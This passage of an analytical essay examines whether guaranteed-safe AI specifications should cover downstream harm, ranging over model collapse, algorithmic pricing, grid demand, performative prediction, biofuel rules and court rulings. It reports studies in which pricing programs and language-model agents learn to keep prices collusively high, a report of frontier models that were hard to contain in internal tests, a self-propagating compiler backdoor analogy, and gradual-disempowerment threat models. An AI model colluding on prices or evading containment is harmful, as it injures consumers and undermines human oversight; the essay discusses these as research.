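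The process is easy to follow with a bell curve. Suppose that a laboratory publishes 100 measurements of some property, drawn from a bell curve with variance V. An analyst fits a curve to them and publishes 100 simulated values, a second analyst fits a curve to those, and so on. If each analyst estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the mean, the estimate is on average 1% too low, because the mean comes from the same 100 values. After g generations the expected variance is

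V × (1 − 1/100)^g

which is about 37% of V after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Unusual values disappear first. In drug data, those could include the rare patients who react badly.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) replies that people don't usually throw away old data when new data arrives. It found that collapse no longer occurs if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. The bell curve behaves in the same way. If each analyst fits a curve to all the values so far, including the original measurements, the expected variance after g generations is

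V × (1 − 1/100) × (1 − 1/400) × … × (1 − 1/(100g²))

The losses shrink so quickly that this never falls below 98% of V, however many generations follow.

The most severe form of model collapse requires people to discard their real data, which few have any reason to do. Even when they keep it, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on the accumulated mixture of real and generated data can still do worse than one trained only on real data. Adding fresh measurements in each round also helps, but the people collecting them need to know which values are measurements and which a model generated. A laboratory can label its own data correctly, but it can't make everyone who copies the data keep the labels.

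### An AI company as a bounded domain

An AI company resembles a bounded domain. Its most capable models may work entirely on its own computers, and its outputs include code and later models, which may learn from the earlier models' text or run on software the earlier models wrote. According to Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing by Anthropic, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and engineers increasingly direct and review the work.

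If an engineer in 2024 had just enough time to read all the code that went out under their name, the same amount of time would now cover about 2% of today's code. Other AI systems can do much of the reviewing, and tests can catch many mistakes. But reviewers with the same base model as the system that wrote the code might share its blind spots, much as the A-Lab's prediction and its check did.

Code that helps make other code can pass on a flaw indefinitely. In a 1984 lecture, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler (a program that turns human-readable code into something a computer can run) that secretly added a back door whenever it compiled the login program. It also added this behavior to any new version of itself that it compiled. Thompson could then delete the behavior from the compiler's readable code, and every later version would still contain it. An AI system that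 writes the training software for its successor is in a similar position, even without malice. A bug in the code that selects training data could affect a successor long after engineers have retired the model that wrote it.

Such worries might lead companies to keep their strongest models for internal use. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

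There is a good case for restricting a model to internal use, because strangers can't ask it to help with a cyberattack, the company can watch everything it does, and switching it off doesn't disrupt millions of customers. This greatly reduces dangers that come mainly from public misuse. It does much less to limit the model's influence on the company's products. If the model writes code that customers run, or text that trains a public successor, its work leaves the company even though its weights don't. Outsiders also have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong with a model they can't use.

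The cryptography findings suggest Anthropic is right about this. Neither company had released the models that found the weaknesses, and both restricted access to the findings. Within days, browser makers had changed their plans and bitcoin owners had lost a great deal of money.

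## Prices, demand and other economic signals

Bitcoin owners lost money whether or not they were customers of Anthropic or OpenAI, because other people heard the news and sold, which lowered the price. Any domain that buys, sells or hires can affect strangers in the same way. If a chip factory orders more helium, hospitals may have to pay more for the helium that cools their MRI scanners. If an automated laboratory hires twenty chemists, a nearby university may struggle to hire its own.

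Economists call a harm or benefit that reaches people through prices a pecuniary externality. Smoke from a factory is an ordinary externality, because it gets into people's lungs whatever happens to prices.

### When a price change counts as harm

Suppose the factory's orders add £100,000 to a hospital's helium bill. The helium supplier receives the same £100,000, and a government that disliked the result could tax the supplier and compensate the hospital. The higher price is also useful because it leads people who can do without helium, such as sellers of party balloons, to leave more for people who can't.

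Economists often leave price changes out when they add up the costs of a project, and a theorem supports this practice. If markets are competitive and complete, meaning roughly that people can trade every good and insure against every risk, and if buyers and sellers know what they are trading, then no rearrangement can make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Under these conditions, price changes move money between people but waste nothing.

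People who write safety specifications have a more practical reason to leave out price effects. Under ARIA's harm formula, harm to one person is enough to count against the AI. If having to pay more for helium were a harm, the factory would fail the specification as soon as it placed an order large enough to raise the price, and so would almost any other business.

But no real economy has complete markets, and Greenwald and Stiglitz showed in 1986 that pecuniary externalities can cause real losses when markets are incomplete. Lenders, for example, can't be sure who will repay, so they ask for collateral. A farmer with land worth £1 million might owe £800,000, the most a bank will lend against it. If land prices fall by 10%, the limit drops to £720,000, and the farmer has to repay £80,000 at once. Even a profitable farm may have to sell fields, which lowers land prices further and puts the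 neighbours in the same position. The buyers get cheap fields, but they may gain much less than the farmers lose.

Greenwald and Stiglitz proved that in economies like this there are generally taxes and subsidies that would leave everyone better off. So one can't dismiss pecuniary externalities on principle, though not all of them are necessarily large. The factory's helium order probably does very little harm.

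### Pricing software

Buyers have more to fear when sellers keep prices high together. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether software could learn to do this without instructions. In their main experiment, two simulated firms sold competing products over and over, and a simple learning program set each firm's price. In every round, both programs chose from 15 prices, knowing only what each firm had charged in the previous round. There were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations with 15 choices in each, so each program kept a table of 3,375 scores. After choosing price a in situation s, it updated one of them:

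Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the firm has just earned, s′ is the new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the best score available there. The learning rate α sets how much new experience replaces old, and δ, usually 0.95, sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their scores.

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and measured

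Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. The result was between 0.7 and 0.9. If each firm would earn £100 under competition and £200 in a perfect cartel, the programs earned £170 to £190.

The high prices don't appear to result from the programs learning badly. When one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level, so undercutting didn't pay. Most of the extra profit disappeared when Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, and also when they lowered δ to 0.35, which made the programs give much less weight to future profits.

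At mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, which is over 2,300 years if prices change daily, or about 19 months if they change every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but the experiment is stronger evidence that software can learn to collude than that shops should expect collusion soon.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of the stations that used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. A summary by two members of the team, also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), describes the four behaviours they tracked: how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local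 weather. The team counted a station as a user if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks, and about 20% of stations met that test.

Stations that buy software may differ from those that don't, perhaps because they have better managers. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software to predict whether a given station would, because headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, whatever the local conditions.

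On this basis, adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did; for example, a margin of 8 cents a litre would become about 11. In those markets, stations also became quicker to match a competitor's price cut but no quicker to follow a rise, which resembles the punishments in the simulation.

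Better management alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, since a well-run station should gain something even if its neighbour has no software. But the researchers inferred which stations used software and couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same product. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies.

Sellers can now have a language model set prices, and it doesn't need 850,000 rounds of practice. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested this in a market where two firms sell identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs end up charging little more than cost in such a market. Language models that saw the full history of both firms' prices and chose one price every round kept prices high. When two language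 models instead received a summary of past results and chose a mixture of prices for the next 25 rounds, prices fell towards cost.

Some pairs of firms with different set-ups fell into a cycle in which one held its price high while the other regularly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only the model and its prompt will miss what determines the price. An auditor also needs to know what information the model receives, how often it acts and whom it competes with. Because competitors are outside the firm, no proof about one firm's software could establish what determines the price without a model of its rivals.

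There may be less collusion in real markets than in studies. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that agents that differ in patience will find it harder to keep prices up, because the less patient one has more to gain from undercutting now. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that most studies cover only two firms, and both theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows.

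Law enforcement has concentrated on software that pools competitors' confidential data. RealPage sells American landlords software that recommends rents every day (Fortune, 2025). The US Justice Department accused the company of using confidential data from competing landlords, and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under the settlement, the software could no longer use competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and any confidential data used to train it would have to be at least a year old. A court-appointed monitor would check compliance.

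In July 2026, a US appeals court revived a similar case against hotels in Atlantic City. According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), the guests who sued alleged that competing hotels each gave current, confidential data to one platform, knew the others were doing the same, and nearly always followed the platform's advice.

The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested shared no secrets and made no agreement. Clark and Ershov say that companies that independently adopt such software don't break competition law in most countries. They suggest that regulators could test algorithms in simulated markets before companies use them, and flag any that punish price cuts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026) go a little further than most current law, since they allow a finding that several firms jointly dominate a market even if the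 firms have no agreement. The Commission adds that algorithms may lead to more such findings, but acknowledges that enforcement has been rare.

### One cheap hour and 100,000 cars

Devices can also cause problems by acting at the same time, as when many car chargers start when the price falls at eleven. *Residential Demand Response* (Muratori and Rizzoni, 2016) simulated large numbers of households whose appliances and electric cars automatically ran at the cheapest times. In the simulations, simple schedules of cheap and expensive hours could create pronounced new peaks in demand.

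To see how large such a peak can be, suppose a region has 100,000 electric cars, each needing two hours of charging at 7 kilowatts. All other demand is 2,000 megawatts at 8 p.m. and 1,700 megawatts at 11 p.m. If drivers get home at a steady rate between 5 and 9 p.m. and plug in immediately, half the cars are charging at 8 p.m. They add 350 megawatts, bringing the peak to 2,350 megawatts.

The grid controller now offers cheap electricity from 11 p.m. If every car waits for it, demand at 8 p.m. falls to 2,000 megawatts, as the operators hoped. But at 11 p.m. all 100,000 cars start charging together and add 700 megawatts, bringing the total to 2,400. This new peak is higher than the old one, and demand reaches it almost instantly.

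Britain requires new home chargers to wait a random time, up to ten minutes by default, before responding to such a signal. This makes demand rise much more gradually, but it wouldn't lower the peak in the example, because every car would still be charging after ten minutes. Muratori and Rizzoni propose giving households different price schedules. If half the cars had to wait until 1 a.m., demand at 11 p.m. would be 2,050 megawatts.

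All 100,000 chargers work correctly, and each would meet a specification that required it to have its car ready by morning at the lowest cost.

### When a forecast changes its own data

The operators could try to learn how customers behave by retraining their model on each evening's results. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this succeeds. In its standard example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on data that the last one helped to create.

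Let θ stand for the model's settings, and let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with those settings. Retraining chooses the settings that would have worked best on the latest data:

θ_next = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θ_now)

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three constants measure different things:

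- ε is the sensitivity of the world to the model. If the settings change by one unit, the distribution of the data moves by at most ε units.
- β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change.
- γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards on either side of its lowest point. A large γ means that the data pin down the best settings firmly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks if this ratio is below 1. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

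Suppose that the grid controller forecasts demand at 11 p.m. and sets the price accordingly. A low forecast leads to a low price, which attracts more cars:

actual demand = 2,000 − s × (forecast − 2,000)

Here s is the change in customers' demand, in megawatts, for each one-megawatt change in the forecast. If the loss is the squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε equals s, so retraining settles when s is below 1. In the table, the first forecast is 1,900 megawatts, and each later forecast equals the previous evening's demand.

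| Evening | Forecast, s = 0.5 | Actual, s = 0.5 | Forecast, s = 1.2 | Actual, s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,900 | 2,050 | 1,900 | 2,120 |
| 2 | 2,050 | 1,975 | 2,120 | 1,856 |
| 3 | 1,975 | 2,013 | 1,856 | 2,173 |
| 4 | 2,013 | 1,994 | 2,173 | 1,793 |

The forecasts converge to 2,000 when s is 0.5, but when s is 1.2 the swings grow by 20% every evening until there are no more cars in the region to switch on or off.

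Suppose a verifier has proved that no line overheats as long as demand at 11 p.m. stays between 1,850 and 2,150 megawatts. With s at 1.2, demand stays in this range for two evenings, so a monitor that compares reality with the model raises no alarm. On the third evening, demand leaves the range and the proof no longer applies. This happens in normal weather and without any equipment failure, because of the retraining that was supposed to keep the model accurate.

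The value of s also depends on people outside the domain. If it is 0.5 today and grows in proportion to the number of electric cars, it will reach 1 when that number doubles, even if nobody changes the controller. Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same distribution of data, so their theorem doesn't cover this kind of change. Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter found in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2012) that prices can become unstable past a related threshold, when consumers respond to them more strongly than producers do.

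Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on a mixture of current and past data settles in more cases than retraining on current data alone. In the example with s at 1.2, training each forecast on the last two evenings instead of one makes the swings die away.

A stable model isn't necessarily a good one. It makes the best predictions for the conditions it has helped to create, but a different model might have created better or more predictable conditions. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the model with the highest possible loss, once one counts each model's effect on the data.

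Aiming directly for the lowest loss has its own danger, as a coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. Suppose that a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the model predicts 0.5 + θ. The stable prediction is 75%, which matches the true chance of heads when the model makes that prediction. But a prediction of 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the true chance is then only about 77%, because the higher prediction biases the coin further towards heads and so makes it easier to predict. A model that predicts customers' behavior could likewise lower its loss by making them more predictable.

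### Charging fuels for cleared land

Regulators have sometimes written rules for market effects even though these are hard to trace. When American refineries turn more corn into ethanol, the price of corn rises. Farmers in other countries grow more corn in response, and some clear forest or grassland to do it, which releases carbon. Researchers call this indirect land-use change. The refinery may be thousands of miles from the forest and have no dealings with the farmer.

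In *Science* in 2008, Searchinger and colleagues estimated that producing an extra 56 billion litres of corn ethanol a year would divert the corn from 12.8 million hectares of American cropland and bring 10.8 million hectares of new land into cultivation around the world. Excluding land clearing, ethanol caused 74 grams of emissions per megajoule by their estimate, compared with 92 for petrol. Clearing added 104 grams when its emissions were spread over 30 years of fuel production, which made ethanol's emissions almost twice those of petrol instead of 20% lower.

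| Estimate or rule for corn ethanol | Land-use emissions, grams per megajoule |
|---|---|
| Searchinger and colleagues, 2008 | 104 |
| California, 2009 | 30 |
| Hertel and colleagues, 2010 | 27 |
| California, 2015 | 19.8 |

Hertel and colleagues got a much lower figure partly because they accounted more fully for other responses to the price. Farmers grow more on existing fields, people consume slightly less, and the leftovers from making ethanol can feed cattle. Ethanol is still worse than petrol if Hertel's 27 grams are added to Searchinger's 74. With California's later figure, ethanol and petrol are about equal.

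California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard adds the land-use figure to each fuel's score. A supplier whose fuels score above the yearly limit has to buy credits from suppliers whose fuels score below it. The regulator makes one estimate of the land-use figure, using an economic model of world agriculture, and every refinery uses that number, so a refinery doesn't have to predict what a farmer in Brazil will do.

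This number may be badly wrong. The highest figure in the table is more than five times the lowest, and later research hasn't consistently lowered the estimate. In 2022, Lark and colleagues studied how the national biofuel mandate had affected American farmland and concluded that corn ethanol was probably at least 24% worse for the climate than petrol. Still, leaving land use out would set the figure at zero, which none of these estimates supports. A rule for an AI-run factory could similarly assign a value to a market effect without proof of which factory caused which harm.

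### Gradual disempowerment

California could write its rule because somebody had noticed the effect and modelled it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power or even disobeying its owner. That effect could be far larger than the one behind California's rule and much harder to attribute to anyone.

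The economic argument starts from the economy's dependence on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages on things they want, so companies profit by making those things. If AI systems do the same work more cheaply, wages shrink, and serving people who live on wages becomes less profitable. Strikes also lose their force because employers can replace the strikers with AI.

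Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose customers to those that don't, so a company that objected to these changes would have trouble holding back. The effects could also spread to politics, since companies that grow rich on AI can lobby for rules that favour it, and a government that relies on taxes from AI profits has less need to keep its citizens content.

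They describe a milder outcome, in which people live comfortably on investments or state support but direct a shrinking part of the economy, and a more severe one, in which AI businesses bid up the prices of land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities. The severe outcome would be a very large pecuniary externality, and if most people had nothing left to sell, they would not share in the sellers' gains.

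One objection is that this has not happened before. Machines have replaced human labour for more than two centuries, yet labour's share of American income has stayed close to 60% for over a hundred years. Kulveit and colleagues answer that looms and calculators each took over a narrow task, so people could move to others, whereas AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work. That is a real difference, but it also means there is little historical evidence about how such an economy would behave.

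People would also still own companies and vote. If AI systems do what their human owners want, it isn't obvious why the economy should stop serving humans. Shareholders could collect the profits, and governments could tax those profits to pay everyone an income.

 

Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership and redistribution could keep people comfortable, at least in the milder outcome. But they worry that both depend on political power, which people may lose along with their economic importance. This is plausible for people who own little, but less so for large shareholders, who could keep much of their influence. The result might then look more like rule by a few rich people than the disempowerment of humanity.

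*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticises such scenarios, and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if progress continues, laws, habits and customers' preferences could slow the replacement of workers enough for governments to respond. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

One of them, Nora Ammann, raises the same concern in a 2026 thesis for ARIA, asking whether institutions can absorb the new technology "without losing the channels" through which people keep them aligned with human interests.

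A specification for a single domain would almost certainly miss an effect that adds up across many systems. Suppose that 10,000 companies each install an AI system that lowers labour's share of national income by 0.005 percentage points. Together they lower it by 50 points, from 60% to 10%. If each specification allowed a fall of up to 0.01 points, every system would pass. If the limit were zero, almost no company could automate anything.

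The do-nothing baseline hides the effect in another way. A factory that leaves its AI switched off may lose its customers to a competitor with AI. If the factory then closes, its workers lose their jobs, just as they would have if it had automated. Because the workers are harmed either way, ARIA's formula assigns no harm to the factory's AI. The formula can give the same result for every other company in the industry, even if all the workers would have kept their jobs had every company left its AI off.

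To detect the loss, someone would have to compare a world with all the systems to a world with none of them. The operator of one factory has no model for making this comparison and no control over the other 9,999 companies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore treats much of this risk as something to manage downstream, through how society adopts AI and whether people whose labour is no longer needed can still afford to live.

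## Must the safety specification cover what happens downstream?

No single operator could prevent gradual disempowerment, which makes it a poor test of what one domain's specification should include. Most downstream harm is easier to trace, and there is a fairly simple argument that the specification should cover it:

1. Developers offer the guarantee as a guarantee about harm, not only about the plant.
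2. Outputs can harm people outside the domain.
3. The AI's choices affect how much harm the outputs do.
4. Nobody else reliably prevents that harm.
5. So the safety specification must cover it.

Suppose a drug laboratory's AI must choose between two molecules that do equally well in its tests, but one of them damages the liver. If the laboratory has told everyone that its AI is guaranteed safe, and nobody downstream will notice the problem in time, leaving liver damage out of the specification is an important omission.

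The premise that outputs can harm people is hard to deny, given examples such as drugs, chips and published attacks on ciphers. The other premises are true of only some outputs.

### Is the guarantee about harm?

ARIA's programme began with a promise about harm. Dalrymple wanted to refute the claim that real-world safety is impossible to define formally. The most ambitious hope was that AI systems with quantitative guarantees would eventually defend humanity against rogue AIs. A proof that no power line overheats is useful, but it achieves far less than that.

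Dalrymple and colleagues' examples are more mixed. One is a "climate agent" that must stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems, so its specification covers most of the planet. Another is an AI that manages a data centre. Its specification covers efficient use of the computers, legal compliance and security, but not what customers do with their results. A customer could use the data centre to write a million fraudulent emails, and the AI would still meet its specification if no law or contract forbade it to serve that customer.

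A defender of guaranteed safe AI can reply that a narrow guarantee is acceptable. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes the approach as safety engineering, and argues that a specification can list the conditions a system must avoid without defining safety in general. In one design, the verifier proves only that a simpler backup controller could still bring the system back to safety, not that the main controller always behaves well. A grid operator might value that guarantee highly. Similarly, a lift's safety certificate is legitimate even though it doesn't cover what people do after they get out.

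I think this reply succeeds against anyone who objects to narrow guarantees as such.

The argument does not apply to an operator who promises only that no line will overheat. It applies once somebody uses the guarantee as a reason to trust the AI with people's safety. In a talk published as *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program that implements it, and reality. There is a substantial gap between each and the next. A regulator who hears "guaranteed safe" will probably take it as a claim about reality.

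An operator can therefore avoid the argument by promising less, which takes less work than modelling more and is often the right choice. But this would give up much of what made the approach attractive. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses AI systems that might be able to exploit human psychology. The aim is to contain such a system while still getting useful information out of it, but that information is a large part of the danger.

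### Other people's choices

The AI in the drug laboratory only proposes a molecule. A company then decides to make it, a doctor prescribes it and a patient swallows it. Arguably, their choices, and not the AI's, determine how much harm the molecule does. The highest courts of Britain and the United States have answered a similar question about oil, and they gave very different answers within a year of each other.

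The British case was *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council* (2024). A developer wanted to extract oil from six wells at Horse Hill in Surrey over 20 years, which required an environmental impact assessment. The developer's assessment covered the greenhouse gases that would escape within the boundary of the well site, but not those from burning the oil elsewhere. The council accepted this and gave permission. Sarah Finch, a local resident, challenged the decision and won in the UK Supreme Court by three votes to two.

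Everyone in the case agreed that people would inevitably burn the oil and that an established method could estimate the emissions. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, reasoned that extracting the oil was both necessary and sufficient for the emissions. The Solicitors Journal's *Making sense of the decision in Finch* quotes him as calling this "the strongest possible form of causal connection". It made no difference that a refinery would process the oil first. Nor did it matter where people would burn it, because the law set no geographical limit and indirect effects often occur far from their source.

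If the oil had stayed in the ground, other producers would have pumped a little more. The UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Finch* (2024) cites an estimate that each barrel left undeveloped reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels in the long run. By that estimate, producing 1,000 barrels at Horse Hill would add 200 to 600 barrels to world consumption. This increase is the effect measured against a do-nothing baseline, and it is still far from zero.

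The American case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), concerned a proposed 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, to report on the railway's environmental effects. The Board's report ran to more than 3,600 pages, but an appeals court found that the Board had not sufficiently considered extra drilling in the basin and extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

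The US Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. The law firm Van Ness Feldman quotes the Court's reasoning that a separate project "breaks the chain of proximate causation" between the railway and that project's effects. The Court also told judges to defer to agencies on the scope of a report. *NEPA's Shrinking Horizon* points out that agencies may still choose to study such effects.

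The ruling's scope isn't entirely clear. *Repealing Environmental Law’s Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law*, a critical essay, complains that the Court didn't settle whether the law excludes these effects altogether or merely lets agencies exclude them. The Congressional Research Service describes the second version, in which an agency may leave out the effects of separate projects if it decides they are remote in time and place. Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues agreed with the result for a narrower reason, that the Board didn't have to study the effects of what people would do with the railway's cargo because it could not reject the railway over them.

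The two courts were interpreting different laws, so their decisions don't contradict each other. But the British majority asked what would happen to the oil, whereas the American majority asked whether somebody else's project came in between. Their tests would therefore lead to different results for the same barrel, even though oil from Utah is just as likely to end up in an engine as oil from Surrey. If engineers applied the American test to AI in a bounded domain, they could leave out almost everything downstream, because another person or company nearly always acts between the output and the harm.

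One reason for the American approach does apply to AI. Environmental reports had come to average more than 600 pages and take more than four years, and in 2023 Congress told agencies to generally keep them to 150 pages and two years. Similarly, a world model that covers more downstream effects takes longer to build and makes every proof harder.

The causal reason applies less well to safety specifications. Lawyers use proximate causation to decide who should answer for a harm, but engineers write a specification to stop the AI from contributing to one. If a grid controller can predict that a low price at 11 p.m. will switch on 100,000 car chargers, it hardly matters that every owner was free to charge at midnight. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach is less suited to problems that depend on individual people, unless their actions average out reliably.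 The combined response of 100,000 drivers may be easier to predict than the response of one hospital manager.

It can be almost certain that someone will make a choice even when no particular person is likely to. Hatfield-Dodds argues that an AI tool that only gives advice won't remain just a tool, because somebody will run it in a loop, asking for the best action as commands for a robot. Suppose that 1,000 people have the tool and each has an independent 1% chance of doing this. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or over 99.99%. In this example, needing a person to turn the advice into action barely reduces the chance that it happens.

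*Finch* still doesn't show that a specification must forbid downstream harm. Both cases were about what a report must contain, and neither law prevents an authority from approving a harmful project. Surrey County Council could have estimated the emissions and given permission anyway. The case therefore supports including predictable downstream effects in the world model more strongly than it supports any particular limit on them.

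### Oil, steel and processors

The judge who first heard *Finch* worried that if an oil well's assessment must include the burning of the oil, a steelworks might have to assess the emissions of every car and aircraft that contains its steel. The UK Supreme Court replied that it is known what people will do with oil, while steel has many possible uses and becomes part of another kind of object, so an assessor might reasonably conclude that no meaningful estimate is possible.

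This contrast gives a useful test for the outputs of an AI system:

| Output | What people will do with it | Can anyone estimate the effects? | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity price for 11 p.m. | Charge cars and run appliances | Yes, from past responses | Oil |
| Drug for scarred lungs | Take it at a stated dose | Partly, after trials | Oil |
| Attack on a widely used cipher | Use it, or replace the cipher | Roughly | Oil |
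| General-purpose processor | Almost anything | No | Steel |
| Theorem in pure mathematics | Usually nothing, occasionally a great deal | No | Steel |

The category depends on the circumstances as well as the object. A processor made to order for a missile company is much closer to oil than the same processor on a shop shelf is.

However, a safety specification can't simply ignore effects that nobody can estimate. Leaving such an effect out of an environmental report may spare the reader some guesswork, but leaving it out of a safety guarantee means assuming it is harmless because nobody can estimate it. Dalrymple and colleagues would rather overestimate the possible effects.

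For human behaviour, one proposal is to check the specification against a list of what each person might do, without assigning probabilities. For the electricity price, the list might run from no cars charging to all 100,000 charging at once, and a cautious controller could pass that test. For a general-purpose processor, a complete list would include guiding a missile, so no processor could meet a specification that forbids causing deaths.

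But the AI's choices may have little influence on that harm. If the factory's AI is choosing between two layouts that work equally well, either could end up in a missile, so the premise that its choices affect how much harm occurs is more or less false. The premise is true for a flaw that leaks passwords, because the flaw depends on the design and would be harmful in a hospital, a bank or a telephone. So a specification can cover faults that would be dangerous in most uses, even when nobody knows how people will use the product.

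Requiring provably unique answers would reduce the AI's influence further, but a unique answer can still do harm. If somebody asks for the most poisonous compound that the laboratory's machines can make, there may be only one correct answer. The harm would then depend on the choice of question, so somebody would have to check the questions.

### Contained use and release

The best argument for leaving downstream harm out of the specification is that other institutions already deal with it. European law on genetically modified organisms divides the work this way.

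Directive 2009/41/EC covers the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms, such as bacteria in a laboratory or a fermentation tank. The user assesses the risk, places the work in one of four classes, from negligible to high risk, and applies the matching containment measures. Directive 2001/18/EC covers the deliberate release of modified organisms into the environment, in field trials or products. It requires a separate assessment, which includes indirect and delayed effects. A laboratory's safety officer is not expected to predict such effects, for example how a new kind of maize will affect butterflies. The directive also holds that releases should grow step by step, with containment reduced at each stage only if the earlier stages went well.

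The rules on contained use protect people outside the laboratory from accidental escapes. For example, if a failure of containment could put those people in serious danger, there must be an emergency plan before the work starts. The other directive covers deliberate release, so a laboratory that follows the contained-use directive perfectly has shown very little about whether it would be wise to release its bacteria on purpose.

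An AI's bounded domain could work similarly. In the bound δ + η, the specification would limit δ, the chance that anything unapproved leaves, and a separate authority would be responsible for η, the chance that an approved output does serious harm. That authority would be better placed than the laboratory to require evidence from outside, compare the outputs of many laboratories, and change its mind without anyone having to rewrite a proof.

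Government may also have a better right to decide. Lord Sales, who dissented in *Finch*, argued that central governments deal with downstream emissions through national policy, and that a local council should not gain practical power over them. His argument is stronger still when applied to a private company. Few people would want an engineer at a grid operator to decide, while writing a specification, how much unemployment is acceptable in exchange for cheaper electricity.

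The majority answered that assessing an effect is different from deciding what to do about it. Finch's solicitors, Leigh Day, write in their memorandum *R (Finch) v Surrey County Council & others* that a planning authority must identify and assess an impact even if it assumes that another control regime will reduce it. At Horse Hill, no other regime could have prevented the emissions once the project went ahead. According to the essay on *Seven County*, American agencies regularly adopt measures to reduce harm they have identified in their own reports, although NEPA doesn't require them to.

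By the same reasoning, a drug laboratory could leave the decision about a molecule to the regulator and still have to predict the molecule's effects as well as it can. This division of responsibility seems fair. The regulator knows more about patients, but perhaps only the laboratory knows that the AI rejected a very similar molecule last week because that molecule killed liver cells.

### Whether the gates keep up

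The division of labour works only if the output has to pass a downstream check, the people running the check can refuse it, and the harm can be detected before it becomes widespread. New drugs meet these conditions fairly well, since companies must test them in trials before selling them. A dataset or a piece of code usually meets none of them, because its author can put it online in a minute. Electricity prices take effect before any outsider could review them.

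A gate that works for human laboratories may also fail when AI greatly increases the number of outputs. Whether it fails depends largely on what happens to the outputs that reviewers don't have time to assess. Suppose an agency can assess 50 products a year and laboratories begin to submit 500. If every product needs approval before it can be sold, 450 have to wait. The delay could be very bad for patients who need one of them, but no product goes on sale without an assessment. If laboratories may sell a product unless the agency objects, all 450 could go on sale unassessed.

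The directive on contained use contains both arrangements. Work in the two most dangerous classes needs the authority's consent. Work in the second-lowest class at premises new to that class may begin 45 days after notification if the authority has not objected. If the number of notifications rose tenfold, officials would have a tenth of the time for each, but work could still begin after 45 days unless they objected.

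Requiring approval doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose the agency catches 99% of dangerous products. If laboratories submit 10 dangerous products a year, one gets through every ten years on average, but if they submit 1,000, ten get through every year. The agency might also respond to political pressure by spending less time on each application, which would lower the share it catches.

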